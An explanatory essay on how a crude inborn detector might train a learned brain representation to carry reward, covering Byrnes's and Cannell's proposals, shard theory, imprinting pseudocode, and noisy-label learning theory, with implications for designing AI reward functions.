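# How a crude innate detector can train a learned concept to carry reward, and whether artificial agents could copy this

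## Why inborn reward has trouble reaching learned concepts

Animals are born with some likes and dislikes but learn most of their concepts later. A newborn likes sweet tastes but has no concept of a friend, a job or an insult, all of which adults react to strongly. Neuroscientists haven't settled how an inborn reaction becomes attached to a learned concept. Programmers face the same difficulty when they want a learning machine to care about a concept, so the question also matters to researchers who hope to give AI systems something like human kindness.

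In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics seems to imply that she thinks her listener is stupid. The listener is stung by the meaning of the words rather than their sound. To grasp that meaning, he has to know who Rita is, follow her grammar, know a little politics and infer what she left unspoken. He learned all of this from experience. His brain represents the insult as a pattern of firing among neurons that took on their meaning during his lifetime. Yet Byrnes thinks the reaction is inborn, and attributes it to a drive to feel liked or admired that genes build into the hypothalamus or the brainstem, below the cortex. The learned pattern therefore has to trigger the inborn circuit somehow.

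Byrnes gives informal reasons for calling the drive inborn. Children crave admiration very early, in situations where it gets them nothing. Byrnes would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure bureaucrat does, even if the bureaucrat could do more for his career. The desire also varies a great deal from person to person, as sensitivity to pain or hunger does, and some psychopaths seem to lack it, whereas a merely useful habit, such as scratching an itch with one's fingernails, turns up in practically everyone. These reasons aren't decisive, because a habit that people learn because approval usually brings benefits might well persist where it brings none, and the Tom Hanks case could be an example.

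The puzzle extends beyond this one drive. An essay in the magazine Asterisk about Byrnes's work gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. People in modern industrial societies learn the category "important scientist" as they grow up, and evolution could not have prepared a circuit for it.

### Reward, labels and the world model

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The reward function is the rule that computes this number. In a chess program, it can be as simple as one point for a win and none for a loss. Neuroscientists describe animals in similar terms, partly because the responses of some dopamine neurons closely match a quantity that reinforcement learning programs compute, the gap between expected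 and actual reward. On this view, an animal's reward function consists of its inborn drives, which reward eating when hungry and penalize getting hurt.

A drive is fairly easy to build when its trigger arrives by a fixed route. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to a circuit that makes the animal run. Genes can specify these connections because both ends are in predictable places.

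Rita's insult has no fixed route. It exists only in the listener's world model, the body of knowledge a brain or AI system learns from experience to predict what it will perceive. Byrnes describes this learning as cataloguing patterns in the sensory input, then patterns among those patterns, and so on. A learned representation is a pattern of activity in the world model that stands for something, such as Rita, politics, or being thought a fool.

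These representations carry no labels because of how a brain acquires them. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, sets out the standard distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, each input comes with a label, such as a picture with the word "giraffe", and the learner adjusts itself until it labels new pictures correctly. In unsupervised learning there are no labels, but a learner that has taken in enough pictures of giraffes and elephants might still sort them into two classes, without a word for either. Zador argues that children cannot rely mainly on labels. One system that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than ten million labelled examples, and a child would have to ask a question every second for months to collect as many. Most of a child's world model must therefore form without labels, as the two animal classes do.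 Such a representation works well for prediction, but it contains nothing that another circuit could use to identify what it represents.

### Why genes cannot lay the wire in advance

The difficulty is clearest in artificial neural networks. A network stores what it learns in its weights, the strengths of the connections between simple units, and training usually starts from random weights. Suppose two copies of a network start from different random weights and train on the same pictures. Both may learn to recognise giraffes, but unit 12 in one copy may do the job of unit 700 in the other, or each copy may spread the job over hundreds of units in its own way. Nothing in the task favours one arrangement. Swapping two units in the same layer, together with all their connections, does not change the function the network computes, so a layer of *n* units has *n*! equivalent orderings (over three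 and a half million for ten units). An engineer who connected unit 12 to the reward function before training could not know what that unit would come to represent.

The problem is harder because learned concepts vary with individual experience. A person who never meets Rita never forms a representation of her, and a person who grows up with another language uses different learned mechanisms to understand the same insult.

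The genome is also too small to list every connection in a mammal's brain. By Zador's figures, the human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, which can hold at most about a gigabyte, while the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with over a thousand connections each. Specifying the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so listing 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, several hundred thousand times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, has nearly the same wiring in every individual, but a mammal's genes can only supply rules by which the brain wires itself.

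The genome is too small to spell out a whole adult world model, but a single extra connection from the reward system to a learned concept would take only a few dozen bits. The obstacle to specifying that connection is that the concept has no consistent location from one brain to the next.

Some broad categories do have roughly predictable locations in the brain. Zador points to the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that specialises in faces in humans and other primates. But each individual learns which faces to recognise, and an innate connection to the whole area would not distinguish Rita from anybody else, let alone Rita being friendly from Rita being contemptuous. Even these broad locations are not fully reliable, since the cortex of a person blind from birth develops a markedly different arrangement of functions.

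### A brain in two parts

The comparison with an untrained network depends on how much of a real brain starts out like one. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, by which he means that its early outputs help the animal no more often than chance. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem and includes in it the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows a genetically specified plan and does useful work from birth. Byrnes calls it the Steering Subsystem because it supplies the rewards and error signals that steer learning in the Learning Subsystem.

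Genes still determine the learning rules, the brain's large-scale layout, and how fast each region learns and at what age, so this is not a blank-slate view. The inborn part of the brain also processes sensory input itself. Besides the visual cortex, which learns, mammals have the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure whose image-processing circuits are mostly inborn. These circuits can respond to movement or to something roughly like a face, but not to political ideas.

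The division is Byrnes's hypothesis, and some of the evidence for it is weaker than the rest. He notes that the cortex has broadly similar circuitry throughout although its areas do very different jobs, which would make sense if one learning procedure received different inputs in different places. He also cites granule cells, tiny neurons that number some 50 billion in the cerebellum alone. Their fine wiring looks random, and the wiring of comparable cells in fruit flies differs even between genetically identical flies. A region that receives randomly mixed inputs must learn what they carry before it can use them. But the largest source of his confidence is that the assumption has helped him explain many other things about brains and behaviour, and a sceptic need not give this reason much weight.

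Many researchers doubt that the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think of the mind as a set of evolved modules, and would probably reject the idea. Others hold that evolution delivers a cortex already partly trained. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. For example, spiders hunt as soon as they hatch, and deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents. Byrnes can account for such behaviour by attributing it to the brainstem and hypothalamus, and he objects that Zador treats the brain as one undifferentiated whole.

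The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to Byrnes but calls his theory "far from validated in its details". It cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory would put most of the inborn complexity. This fits the theory, but regions that regulate hormones, temperature, breathing and sleep might need many cell types anyway.

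The exact percentage matters little here. The important disagreement is over whether concepts like "someone looks down on me" are inborn. If the cortex had an inborn representation of that concept in a fixed place, much of the puzzle would go away. But the listener's reaction to Rita would be as hard to explain as before if the cortex started out only with some useful machinery for detecting edges or voices.

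### The grounding problem

Assuming they are not, the grounding problem is how to connect inborn circuits to the right unlabelled representation in a learned world model. The name comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how the symbols in a thinking system connect to the things they refer to. Byrnes's version is about connecting two things that are both inside the brain.

Byrnes argues that a learning algorithm needs a "ground truth" signal, something that indicates what the right output would have been. He objects that this signal is left out when people say the brain learns to connect inborn reward to learned concepts as it learns everything else. The signal is missing whichever type of learning one tries.

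Take supervised learning first, in its simplest form. A circuit receives many signals from the world model, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up to give an output. After each example, every weight changes by

learning rate × (target − output) × input signal.

If the circuit should have responded and did not, the rule increases the weights on whatever inputs were active. Over many examples, the circuit comes to respond to the right representation, even if that representation's location in the world model is random. But the rule needs a target, which for the listener would have to be high when Rita is being contemptuous and low when she is not. A brain with an inborn circuit that could supply that signal would have no grounding problem to solve.

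Unsupervised learning needs no target, and it may well produce a representation of contempt, since contempt is useful to predict. But without a target, it can't train an inborn circuit to respond to that representation as something bad rather than as one more fact about Rita.

Reinforcement learning can attach value to a representation if reward already comes from some other source. If Rita's good opinion regularly led to food or safety, the listener would come to want it, much as people want money. The wish for approval would then be a learned strategy for satisfying other drives. Many social wishes may work this way, and these pose no special puzzle. Byrnes uses the examples of young children and Tom Hanks to argue that at least one such wish does not.

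He also concedes that the problem may have no solution, in which case the brain cannot work the way he thinks and he would have to drop the assumption of learning from scratch. He does not believe this, but he describes his own suggestions as general ideas about what an answer might look like, without much research behind them.

### The same problem in an artificial agent

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers a future AI system that learns as he thinks brains do, through reinforcement learning with a world model that keeps growing. Programmers can write any reward function they like into the system's source code, and he thinks this choice is by far their most important opportunity to influence what the system ends up wanting. Human drives are an obvious source of ideas, since they sometimes produce compassion, helpfulness and respect for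 norms. Byrnes would copy only some of them, keeping the reward people get from a friend's happiness or good opinion and leaving out bloodlust and teenage angst.

Reward code can refer to a camera pixel or a microphone sample because the programmer knows where those numbers arrive. But before it can refer to "this person is pleased with me", someone has to find out which activity in the trained system represents that concept. Byrnes therefore lists concepts of human emotion that are "legible outside the learned model" as the first ingredient of any such design.

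Engineers, unlike evolution, can open up a trained system and search for the representation of a concept. In his account of learning from scratch, Byrnes warns against depending on this, because some of what a system learns may be impossible to describe, there may be millions of entries to check, and the entries will keep changing as the system learns. Genes cannot inspect a brain, yet people care what a particular acquaintance thinks of them. If they care because of an inborn drive, biology has some method that works without inspection, and designers might be able to copy it.

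Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence to come from designs resembling the brain rather than from today's large language models. If he is wrong, we can learn little about AI safety from his model, according to the essay in Asterisk.

In the proposed method, a crude inborn detector, such as a circuit in a gosling's brain that responds to any roughly mother-like object, supplies the missing target. A second circuit learns which representation in the world model accompanies the detector's firing. Its output then carries the reward along a connection that genes can specify in advance. Evidence on whether this happens, and whether it can work in a machine, comes from imprinting experiments with chicks and ducklings, studies of face detection in newborns and monkeys, computer models, and machine-learning experiments in which a weak teacher trains a more capable learner.

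## The proposed mechanism, step by step

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, named one version of this method correlation-guided proxy matching. He explained it to Byrnes in the comments on *Is RL involved in sensory processing*, Byrnes's older post about whether reward shapes how the brain processes sights and sounds. Cannell's main example is sexual attraction. What people find attractive depends on symmetry, body fat and the ratios between features, and he doubts that a small inborn circuit could compute something so complicated. The visual cortex could learn to compute it, but that raises the grounding problem again.

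### Finding the counterpart

In Cannell's account, genes build a crude detector, such as a circuit that responds to a roughly human shape. As the cortex learns to see, it forms a simple early representation of the human body. The same sights activate the detector and this representation, so the two tend to fire together. During a sensitive period, the part of early life when this kind of learning is possible, the brain uses that overlap to find the matching neurons in the cortex and connects them to the inborn circuits for attraction. From then on, those circuits benefit from whatever else the cortex learns about bodies.

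Cannell compares the early representation to a larva. The genome only has to contain a rough match for this early form, and learning produces the mature one.

A short formula captures the search. Let *d* be the crude detector's output from moment to moment, and *r*ᵢ the activity of the *i*-th representation in the world model. The counterpart is the representation for which

corr(*d*, *r*ᵢ)

is highest over the sensitive period. The correlation is 1 if the two always rise and fall together and 0 if they have no linear relation.

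Suppose that over 100 moments a gosling has its mother in view 40 times. The crude detector fires at 36 of those moments and, by mistake, at 6 of the other 60. A representation that is active exactly when the mother is in view then has a correlation of about 0.79 with the detector. For a representation of a sibling, active at 50 moments, 30 of which coincide with the detector's firing, the correlation is about 0.36. For one of grass, active at 80 moments with 34 coinciding, it is about 0.02. The mother's representation therefore has by far the highest correlation, even though the detector was wrong at 10 of the 100 moments.

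This calculation doesn't depend on where the representation sits in the brain. But it picks out whatever matches best, so if the mother and the sibling always appeared together, it couldn't separate them.

Cannell sees this mechanism as an efficient use of the genome. Encoding a neuron's address would take less information but wouldn't be reliable. The layout of the cortex makes the right neuron somewhat easier to find, because neurons with related meanings tend to cluster.

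### The gosling in pseudocode

Byrnes works out a similar idea for filial imprinting, in which a young bird comes to follow a particular object, normally its mother. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he places the crude detector in the optic tectum, the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus. This detector can't be very discerning, since goslings separated from their mother will imprint on boots and boxes. The learned detector is a second circuit, which Byrnes calls the MOMMY Thought Assessor. Its inputs come mainly from visual representations in the world model, and genes fix where its output goes.

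In Byrnes's sketch, the tectum's output is the target for supervised training of the learned detector between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. After 16 hours, the error is always zero, so the connections stop changing.

```
# Fixed by genes: detector(), the time window, the reward rule
# Learned: world_model() and the weights w

at each moment:
    r = world_model(senses)          # activity of learned representations
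    m = squash(sum of w[i] * r[i])   # learned detector's output, 0 to 1
    d = detector(image)              # crude detector's output, 0 to 1

    if 13 hours <= age <= 16 hours:
        error = d - m
    else:
        error = 0

    for each i:
        w[i] = w[i] + rate * error * r[i]

    reward = other_drives + strength * m
```

Byrnes describes only the updates that raise the learned detector's output when the crude detector fires. The pseudocode also lowers that output when the crude detector doesn't fire, because a circuit trained only on positive cases could learn to respond to everything.

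The last line solves the grounding problem for this one concept, because *m* always leaves by the same route, wherever the mother is represented. The gosling then gets reward for being near its mother and looking at her, and also for planning to reach her, since such a plan activates some of the same representations. This reward alone could favour a gosling that sits still and imagines its mother. Byrnes leaves room for a more elaborate reward, in which the tectum might, for example, keep detecting whether the object is moving.

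He offers all this as practice in thinking about algorithms. He thinks it is plausible, but he had not read the imprinting literature deeply enough to know whether it is correct.

### One circuit or two

Byrnes told Cannell that their ideas were close but placed in different parts of the brain. In Cannell's first description, the neurons that compute attraction change their inputs. Early in life they respond to signals from the first stages of vision, and after the sensitive period they respond to the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage where neurons represent whole objects. In Byrnes's description, the superior colliculus computes whether the scene fits the crude pattern, and this computation stays fixed. Part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, uses the result as its training signal and gets most of its inputs from the inferotemporal cortex. Both regions send their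 outputs to the hypothalamus and brainstem, perhaps to the same neurons, so no neurons have to switch inputs.

Cannell asked why the amygdala couldn't also hold the crude detector. Byrnes answered that crude detection and learning need opposite kinds of circuit. A learner does better with many adjustable connections, but a crude detector can't have any because nothing is available to adjust them. He also thinks that all visual signals reaching the amygdala have passed through at least one stage of random wiring, which scrambles them in a way that a learner can handle but a fixed circuit can't. For the same reason, he expects the superior colliculus to detect faces and snakes from signals that bypass the cortex. He thinks the signals it also receives from the visual cortex play no part in this kind of detection. Cannell said he would be persuaded that the colliculus helps compute the reward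 of complex sights if its inputs turned out to shift from early to late visual cortex as an animal grows up.

The difference between searching for a counterpart and training a separate circuit is smaller than it looks. Suppose the learned detector simply adds up weighted inputs, and the representations vary independently of one another. The weights that best predict the crude detector, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, are then

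*w*ᵢ = cov(*d*, *r*ᵢ) / var(*r*ᵢ),

which is just the correlation on a different scale. Byrnes makes the same point in words, and guesses without much confidence that the amygdala's circuit is about one layer deeper than this.

But unlike a search, which selects an existing representation, a trained circuit can build one from parts. If a gosling's world model has no single representation of its mother, the circuit can combine those for her size, colour and way of moving. This flexibility means it could also learn to reproduce the crude detector's mistakes. Cannell therefore suspects that training on crude labels isn't quite enough, and that the learner also has to use what the cortex has learned about which images naturally belong together.

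They also differ over what becomes of the crude detector. Cannell thinks the learned circuit has to take over completely, because it should be strictly better and because a lasting takeover would explain why birds that imprint on the wrong thing don't recover. Byrnes treats this as optional, so the crude detector might or might not lose influence with age.

In his sketch of a young child's fear of strangers, the crude detector stays in use, and learning changes only the response to it. Inborn circuits detect from sight, sound and smell that an adult is probably present, and by default they trigger fear. Predictors in the learning part of the brain estimate how the situation will feel. At the first meeting they make no particular prediction, so the child is frightened, and they learn to predict fear from this person. If the stranger stays, plays and does no harm, the fear subsides and the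 predictors learn to predict calm. At the next meeting the detector fires again, but the prediction of calm overrides the default fear.

Showing a goose to a gosling that has imprinted on a boot could in principle distinguish the two views. If the learned circuit has fully taken over, the goose should attract the gosling only to the extent that it resembles the boot. If the crude detector still contributes, the goose should attract the gosling more than that resemblance would explain.

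### Labels, attention and timing

Byrnes took the idea further in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), using fear of spiders as his first example. An inborn circuit responds to a scuttling motion. It may wrongly respond to a centipede and miss an odd-looking venomous spider that keeps still. Yet people also get nervous when told there is a spider behind them, even though they haven't seen it move.

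Byrnes explains this with what he calls a short-term predictor, a more general form of the gosling's learned detector. It has a context (signals from the world model), an output, and a supervisor (the inborn reaction it learns to predict). After enough encounters, the word "spider" or a dark corner of the basement raises its output, which can set off the inborn reaction without the crude detector.

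Training can go wrong if the brain is busy with something else when the teaching signal arrives. Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of view. The crude detector fires, but the active representations are about Taylor Swift, so the predictor would learn to respond to her with alarm. He proposes that the detector also triggers an orienting reflex. The eyes and head turn towards the spider, and attention shifts involuntarily to what the eyes see. This drives out the daydream, so the predictor learns from thoughts about the spider instead. Byrnes adds that the predictor's learning rate is zero unless the person is attending to what is in view. A remembered spider can therefore cause a shiver without changing what the predictor has learned.

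A crude detector can thus teach in three ways, and each acts on a different factor in the training rule, *rate × error × input*. Labelling supplies the target from which the rule computes the error, as when the tectum's output marks a scene as mother-like. Directing attention changes the inputs, because it determines which representations are active when the label arrives. Opening or closing learning changes the rate. (The gosling's sensitive period ends when the error goes to zero, which has the same effect.)

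According to Byrnes, the cortex learns visual concepts mainly while the animal attends to what it sees, so a detector that directs attention influences which concepts form even when it provides no label. He thinks babies learn speech more readily than birdsong partly because an inborn circuit makes them attend to voice-like sounds. He suspects this circuit is less active than usual in otherwise bright children who take little notice of speech and learn to talk late. Cannell replies that speech is by far the most common complex sound in a baby's life, so a baby may not need any such bias. Neither argument settles the question, because most babies hear a great deal of speech whether or not they have the circuit.

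If a newborn turns towards face-like patterns, something inborn is directing its gaze, but this doesn't show that the same signal trains a second circuit or that reward comes to depend on that circuit. Cannell accepts that the superior colliculus steers an infant's gaze, but doubts that it has much to do with an adult's choice to look at a painting for several minutes. Byrnes points out that the colliculus sends signals to the midbrain regions that release dopamine, so it could contribute to reward directly.

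### Other people's feelings

A crude detector can recognize mothers or spiders by shape and movement, but no such simple pattern corresponds to a friend being pleased. Cannell hopes that crude detectors for facial expressions and tones of voice could be enough when combined with some way of simulating what another person feels. Byrnes uses a person's own feelings as the training labels.

Byrnes begins with inborn circuits that respond to conspecifics (members of the same species). In humans, these circuits would react to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. He proposes that they all switch on a single signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A short-term predictor also learns to switch on the flag, so it can come on when a person is only thinking about somebody. Byrnes doesn't know where the flag is, but he suggests finding an inborn face detector,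 tracing its outputs, and testing each place they reach.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* illustrates the next step with an employee whose boss, Zoe, is a tyrant. The employee has two predictors of physiological arousal, or being keyed up. One uses visual representations as context and learns that seeing Zoe means a stressful conversation. The other uses representations of bodily feelings and trains only while the employee is attending to his own body. It learns only that feeling keyed up goes with being keyed up, which seems trivial.

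When Zoe walks in, the flag comes on and briefly draws the employee's attention away from his own body. The orienting reflex has just turned his thoughts to Zoe, so if his cortex represents any feeling, it is probably one he associates with her, such as the stress in her voice. The second predictor responds to this representation as it would to his own stress. Its learning rate is now zero, so the difference between her state and his doesn't disrupt its training. Because the flag is on, an inborn circuit can treat the predictor's output as information about Zoe.

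Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second and needn't involve any sympathy. He suggests that another inborn signal classes the other person as friend or enemy. A friend's pleasure then produces reward, which leads to compassion, and an enemy's pleasure produces the opposite, which leads to spite. The circuit is most active when someone makes eye contact with us or says hello, and at those moments they are usually thinking about us. Reward therefore comes to depend heavily on how others feel about us. Byrnes later named the reward from others feeling well Sympathy Reward, and the reward from others thinking well of us Approval Reward. Rita's insult would sting because the listener's world model connects it with her displeasure while she is looking at him.

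In this account, the crude detector only indicates that a person is present, and the rest depends on attention shifting at the right moment. This is hard to check because, as Byrnes warns, people don't notice gaps in their attention that last a fraction of a second, so introspection can't confirm them. He is very confident about the inborn detectors, the flag and the predictors, and fairly confident about the role of attention, but he calls the circuits for particular social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best. The account is also limited because it lets inborn circuits react only to what somebody seems to feel. They couldn't use the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, because they have no signal that corresponds to saxophones.

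### What the mechanism takes for granted

Either version works only if concepts are learned, a usable crude detector exists, the right representation is present during the sensitive period, and the reward system can use the result. Each of these assumptions is open to challenge.

Nativists, who hold that some concepts are inborn, reject the assumption about learning. Byrnes cites Pinker and Gary Marcus as advocates of the view that the genome separately specifies the logic of intuitive botany, intuitive physics and grammar. If the genome also specified "mother" or "person", with a fixed connection to reward, no matching would be necessary. Byrnes rejects this view of the cortex but still thinks the genome specifies a great deal, and that a full description of the human reward function might run to thousands of lines of pseudocode.

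A nativist could argue, with some justification, that the conspecific flag is already close to an inborn concept of a person. It responds to sight, sound, smell and touch, and changes how the animal interprets what it perceives. But the flag alone can't support reasoning about who somebody is or what they believe, and Rita's listener needs to know those things too.

Another objection comes from behaviour genetics, which studies how far genes account for differences between people. The 2022 critique *The heritability of human values* raises a similar objection to another theory that starts from learning. But heritability alone doesn't show that concepts are inborn. Political attitudes are partly heritable, yet nobody is born with a concept of a political party. Genes could produce such differences by changing how strongly particular rewards act or how fast a brain region learns. A reply in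 the discussion of that critique adds that the inborn reward function changes with age, as when sex drive rises at puberty.

The assumption that a usable crude detector exists looks weakest for abstract concepts. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner infers that genes can't directly specify a circuit that detects, for example, when a person is thinking about family, cheating on a partner, or somebody's higher status. He doesn't object to an inborn detector for cute faces, because it could connect directly to cells in the retina. Byrnes tries to cover some of the harder cases without a separate detector for each by using a person's own feelings as labels.

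Even a simple detector may not be strictly inborn. Turner cites a 1950s dispute in which Daniel Lehrman criticised Konrad Lorenz for calling the pecking of newly hatched chicks innate. Lehrman pointed to research by Kuo that traced the pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg. A preference present at hatching could likewise come from earlier experience. The mechanism could still work, since it requires only that the detector be reliable and that its output be in a predictable place, but the detector's own origin would remain unexplained.

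Timing is a more serious difficulty. A gosling 13 hours old has had very little time to learn what a mother is, so its learned detector may respond to a particular appearance. That would be enough for following but falls short of an adult's concept. Cannell's larva is meant to solve this, provided that the early representation develops into the mature one and stays in the same place. If the cortex reorganises instead, the frozen weights will still be attached to the same neurons, but those neurons may now represent something else. Cannell also recalls reading that spontaneous activity in the womb trains the visual cortex on simple face-like patterns, which would give the matching some learned patterns to use at birth.

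The reward system might also corrupt the concept it depends on. Byrnes gives the example of the pleasure of opening a report card and finding top grades, which depends on the cortex reading the card correctly. If reward also trained the parts of the cortex that do the reading, they could learn to see an A+ on every card. Byrnes avoids this by having those areas learn only from prediction errors, while reward trains the areas that choose thoughts and actions.

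Cannell thinks the danger is exaggerated, because a DeepMind program learned to play Atari games with rewards shaping its whole network, including the first stages of vision. Byrnes answers that the score in those games came from outside the network, where wishful thinking couldn't alter it. He adds that a program misled by wishful thinking lost the game and started again, whereas an animal has to survive its mistakes. His answer seems right for the gosling's learned detector, which produces reward from the animal's own representations. But it requires the brain to keep the two kinds of learning separate, and Byrnes has already had to make an exception for the inferotemporal cortex, which receives signals from a region central to reward learning.

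### Values from simple rewards

Turner's essay also considers whether genes could refer directly to learned concepts, which would make the mechanism unnecessary. He says at least one of three things must be true: genes found a way to do this that AI designers could copy, genes found a way that designers could not copy, or genes cannot refer directly to most of the concepts people care about. Turner argues for the last. He put the chance that genes refer directly to several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3% partly because of Lehrman's argument.

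Proxy matching doesn't obviously conflict with Turner's view. His main argument is that genes can't specify a concept's location in advance, and proxy matching doesn't require them to. He allows that evolution might have found another kind of circuit for detecting thoughts about people, but he thinks this is implausible and prefers explanations that don't need what he calls a fancy workaround.

He and Quintin Pope later developed such an explanation, called shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises it with the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates the reward system, and the brain strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. After many such events, the person has a lasting tendency to favour the friend's company in similar situations. The reward system still responds to something simple, and no mechanism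 had to locate the concept of a friend.

A later reviewer of Turner's essay objected that genes have more access to learned concepts than he allows. Control circuits evolved before the cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting bodily signals that those circuits influence. Thinking about an armed stranger, for instance, sets off bodily fear. On this view, concepts that matter for survival are connected to the older circuits by default. Turner agreed that some of this probably happens, but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts. Byrnes's short-term predictors could form such connections, though he gives them a specific teaching signal that the reviewer leaves out.

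Shard theory is simpler than the proposals of Cannell and Byrnes because it needs only a crude detector, reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning. The main difference is where reward comes from after learning. In the smile example, the inborn response to smiles remains the source, so if the smiles stopped for good, the attraction they had built up should weaken unless something else sustained it. A learned detector that had stopped training would keep producing reward without smiles. Young birds allow a cleaner test of this difference than friendships do, because an experimenter can control what the birds see from the moment they hatch, while friends also provide help, jokes and company.

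## When a learner can outdo the crude detector that trains it

To explain his doubt about crude labels, Cannell asked Byrnes to imagine a collection of pictures in which 20% show cats and the only labels come from a simple, unreliable cat detector. Could a learner trained on those labels become a good cat detector? The gosling is in much the same position, with its tectum supplying the unreliable labels. Mathematical work on bad labels, which goes back to the 1980s, shows that the learner can succeed even if most of the pictures the detector labels as cats show something else, but success depends on which pictures the detector gets wrong.

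### Hits and false alarms

The crude detector's hit rate *h* is the share of cat pictures on which it fires, and its false-alarm rate *f* is the share of other pictures on which it fires. The learner receives each picture's features, such as colours and shapes, and a record of whether the detector fired, but not whether the picture really shows a cat. With enough examples, the learner can learn how often the detector fires on pictures with given features.

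Now assume that once we know whether a picture shows a cat, its other features tell us nothing more about whether the detector will fire. A tabby on a sofa is then as likely to set it off as a black cat in the snow, and a dog is no likelier to do so than a teapot. For any picture,

P(fires | picture) = *h* · P(cat | picture) + *f* · (1 − P(cat | picture))

= *f* + (*h* − *f*) · P(cat | picture).

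If *h* is larger than *f*, this quantity rises linearly with the probability that the picture shows a cat. A learner that predicts the detector's firing therefore ranks pictures correctly by how likely they are to show a cat, and the detector's mistakes change only the scale of its output. With *h* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.2, the output settles near 0.7 for an obvious cat and near 0.2 for an obvious teapot. In the gosling's pseudocode, that 0.2 would be a small reward that the bird gets whatever it looks at, so it wouldn't draw the bird towards anything in particular.

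The same assumption guarantees that a search for the best-matching representation finds the right one. If *c* is 1 for cat pictures and 0 for others, then for any representation *r*,

corr(*d*, *r*) = corr(*d*, *c*) · corr(*c*, *r*).

The last factor is at most 1, so no representation can correlate with the detector better than "cat" does.

### The same error rates with a different result

Suppose the collection is 20% cats, 20% dogs and 60% other things, and the learner's world model has one representation for "cat" and another for "cat or dog". In case A, the detector fires on 70% of cats and 20% of everything else. Out of 1,000 pictures, it fires on 140 cats and 160 other things, so 53% of its firings are false alarms. In case B, it fires on 70% of cats, 70% of dogs and 1 in 30 of the rest, which is 140 cats, 140 dogs and 20 other things. There are again 160 false alarms.

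| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on cats | 70% | 70% |
| Fires on dogs | 20% | 70% |
| Fires on other things | 20% | 3.3% |
| Overall false-alarm rate | 20% | 20% |
| Correlation with "cat" | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with "cat or dog" | 0.27 | 0.71 |

The hit rate and the overall false-alarm rate are the same in both cases, yet the search picks "cat" in case A and "cat or dog" in case B. More pictures would only make the learner more certain of the wrong answer in case B. If the total number of false alarms stays at 160, the search picks "cat or dog" once the detector fires on about 39% of dogs, which is still a lower rate than for cats.

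Counting mistakes could hide the problem. In case B, the detector is wrong on 220 of the 1,000 pictures (60 missed cats and 160 false alarms). A learner that settles on "cat or dog" is wrong on only 200, so it outdoes the detector by this measure even though it treats every dog as a cat.

### What theory says about random mistakes

Case A is close to a problem that Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrated with a customs officer who is learning to recognise smugglers. Now and then a search misses a smuggler's stash, or an innocent traveller turns out to be carrying somebody else's contraband. In their model, each label is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the others and of what the example looks like. A rule that is really wrong on a fraction *e* of examples then disagrees with the labels at the rate

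η + (1 − 2η) · *e*.

As long as η is below one half, the correct rule disagrees with the search results least often, so the officer can choose the rule with the lowest rate of disagreement. Diochnos's survey *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) points out that the ordering of the rules holds even if none of them is entirely correct, so the learner still ends up with the best one available.

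Noise does make learning slower. Following Angluin and Laird's proof, a learner choosing among *N* rules needs at most about

2 · ln(2*N*/δ) / (ε² · (1 − 2η)²)

examples to find a rule that is wrong less than a fraction ε of the time, with a chance of failure below δ. Take 1,000 rules, a permitted error of 10% and a 1% chance of failure. With perfect labels, 115 examples are enough. If 20% of the labels are wrong the formula gives about 6,800, and if 40% are wrong it gives about 61,000. The number of rules matters much less, which is convenient for a brain with a great many representations to search. Going from a thousand rules to a million raises the 6,800 only to about 10,600.

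These figures are enough even in the worst case, and an easy problem may need far fewer examples. But they hold only if the examples are independent. Byrnes's three-hour training window for the gosling contains 10,800 seconds, and one look per second at the same hen would produce 10,800 nearly identical pictures.

A crude detector may also miss cats more often than it raises false alarms, or the reverse. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, proved that any concept learnable with equal error rates is also learnable with unequal ones if the miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to less than 1. Since the miss rate is 1 − *h*, this is the same condition as *h* > *f*.

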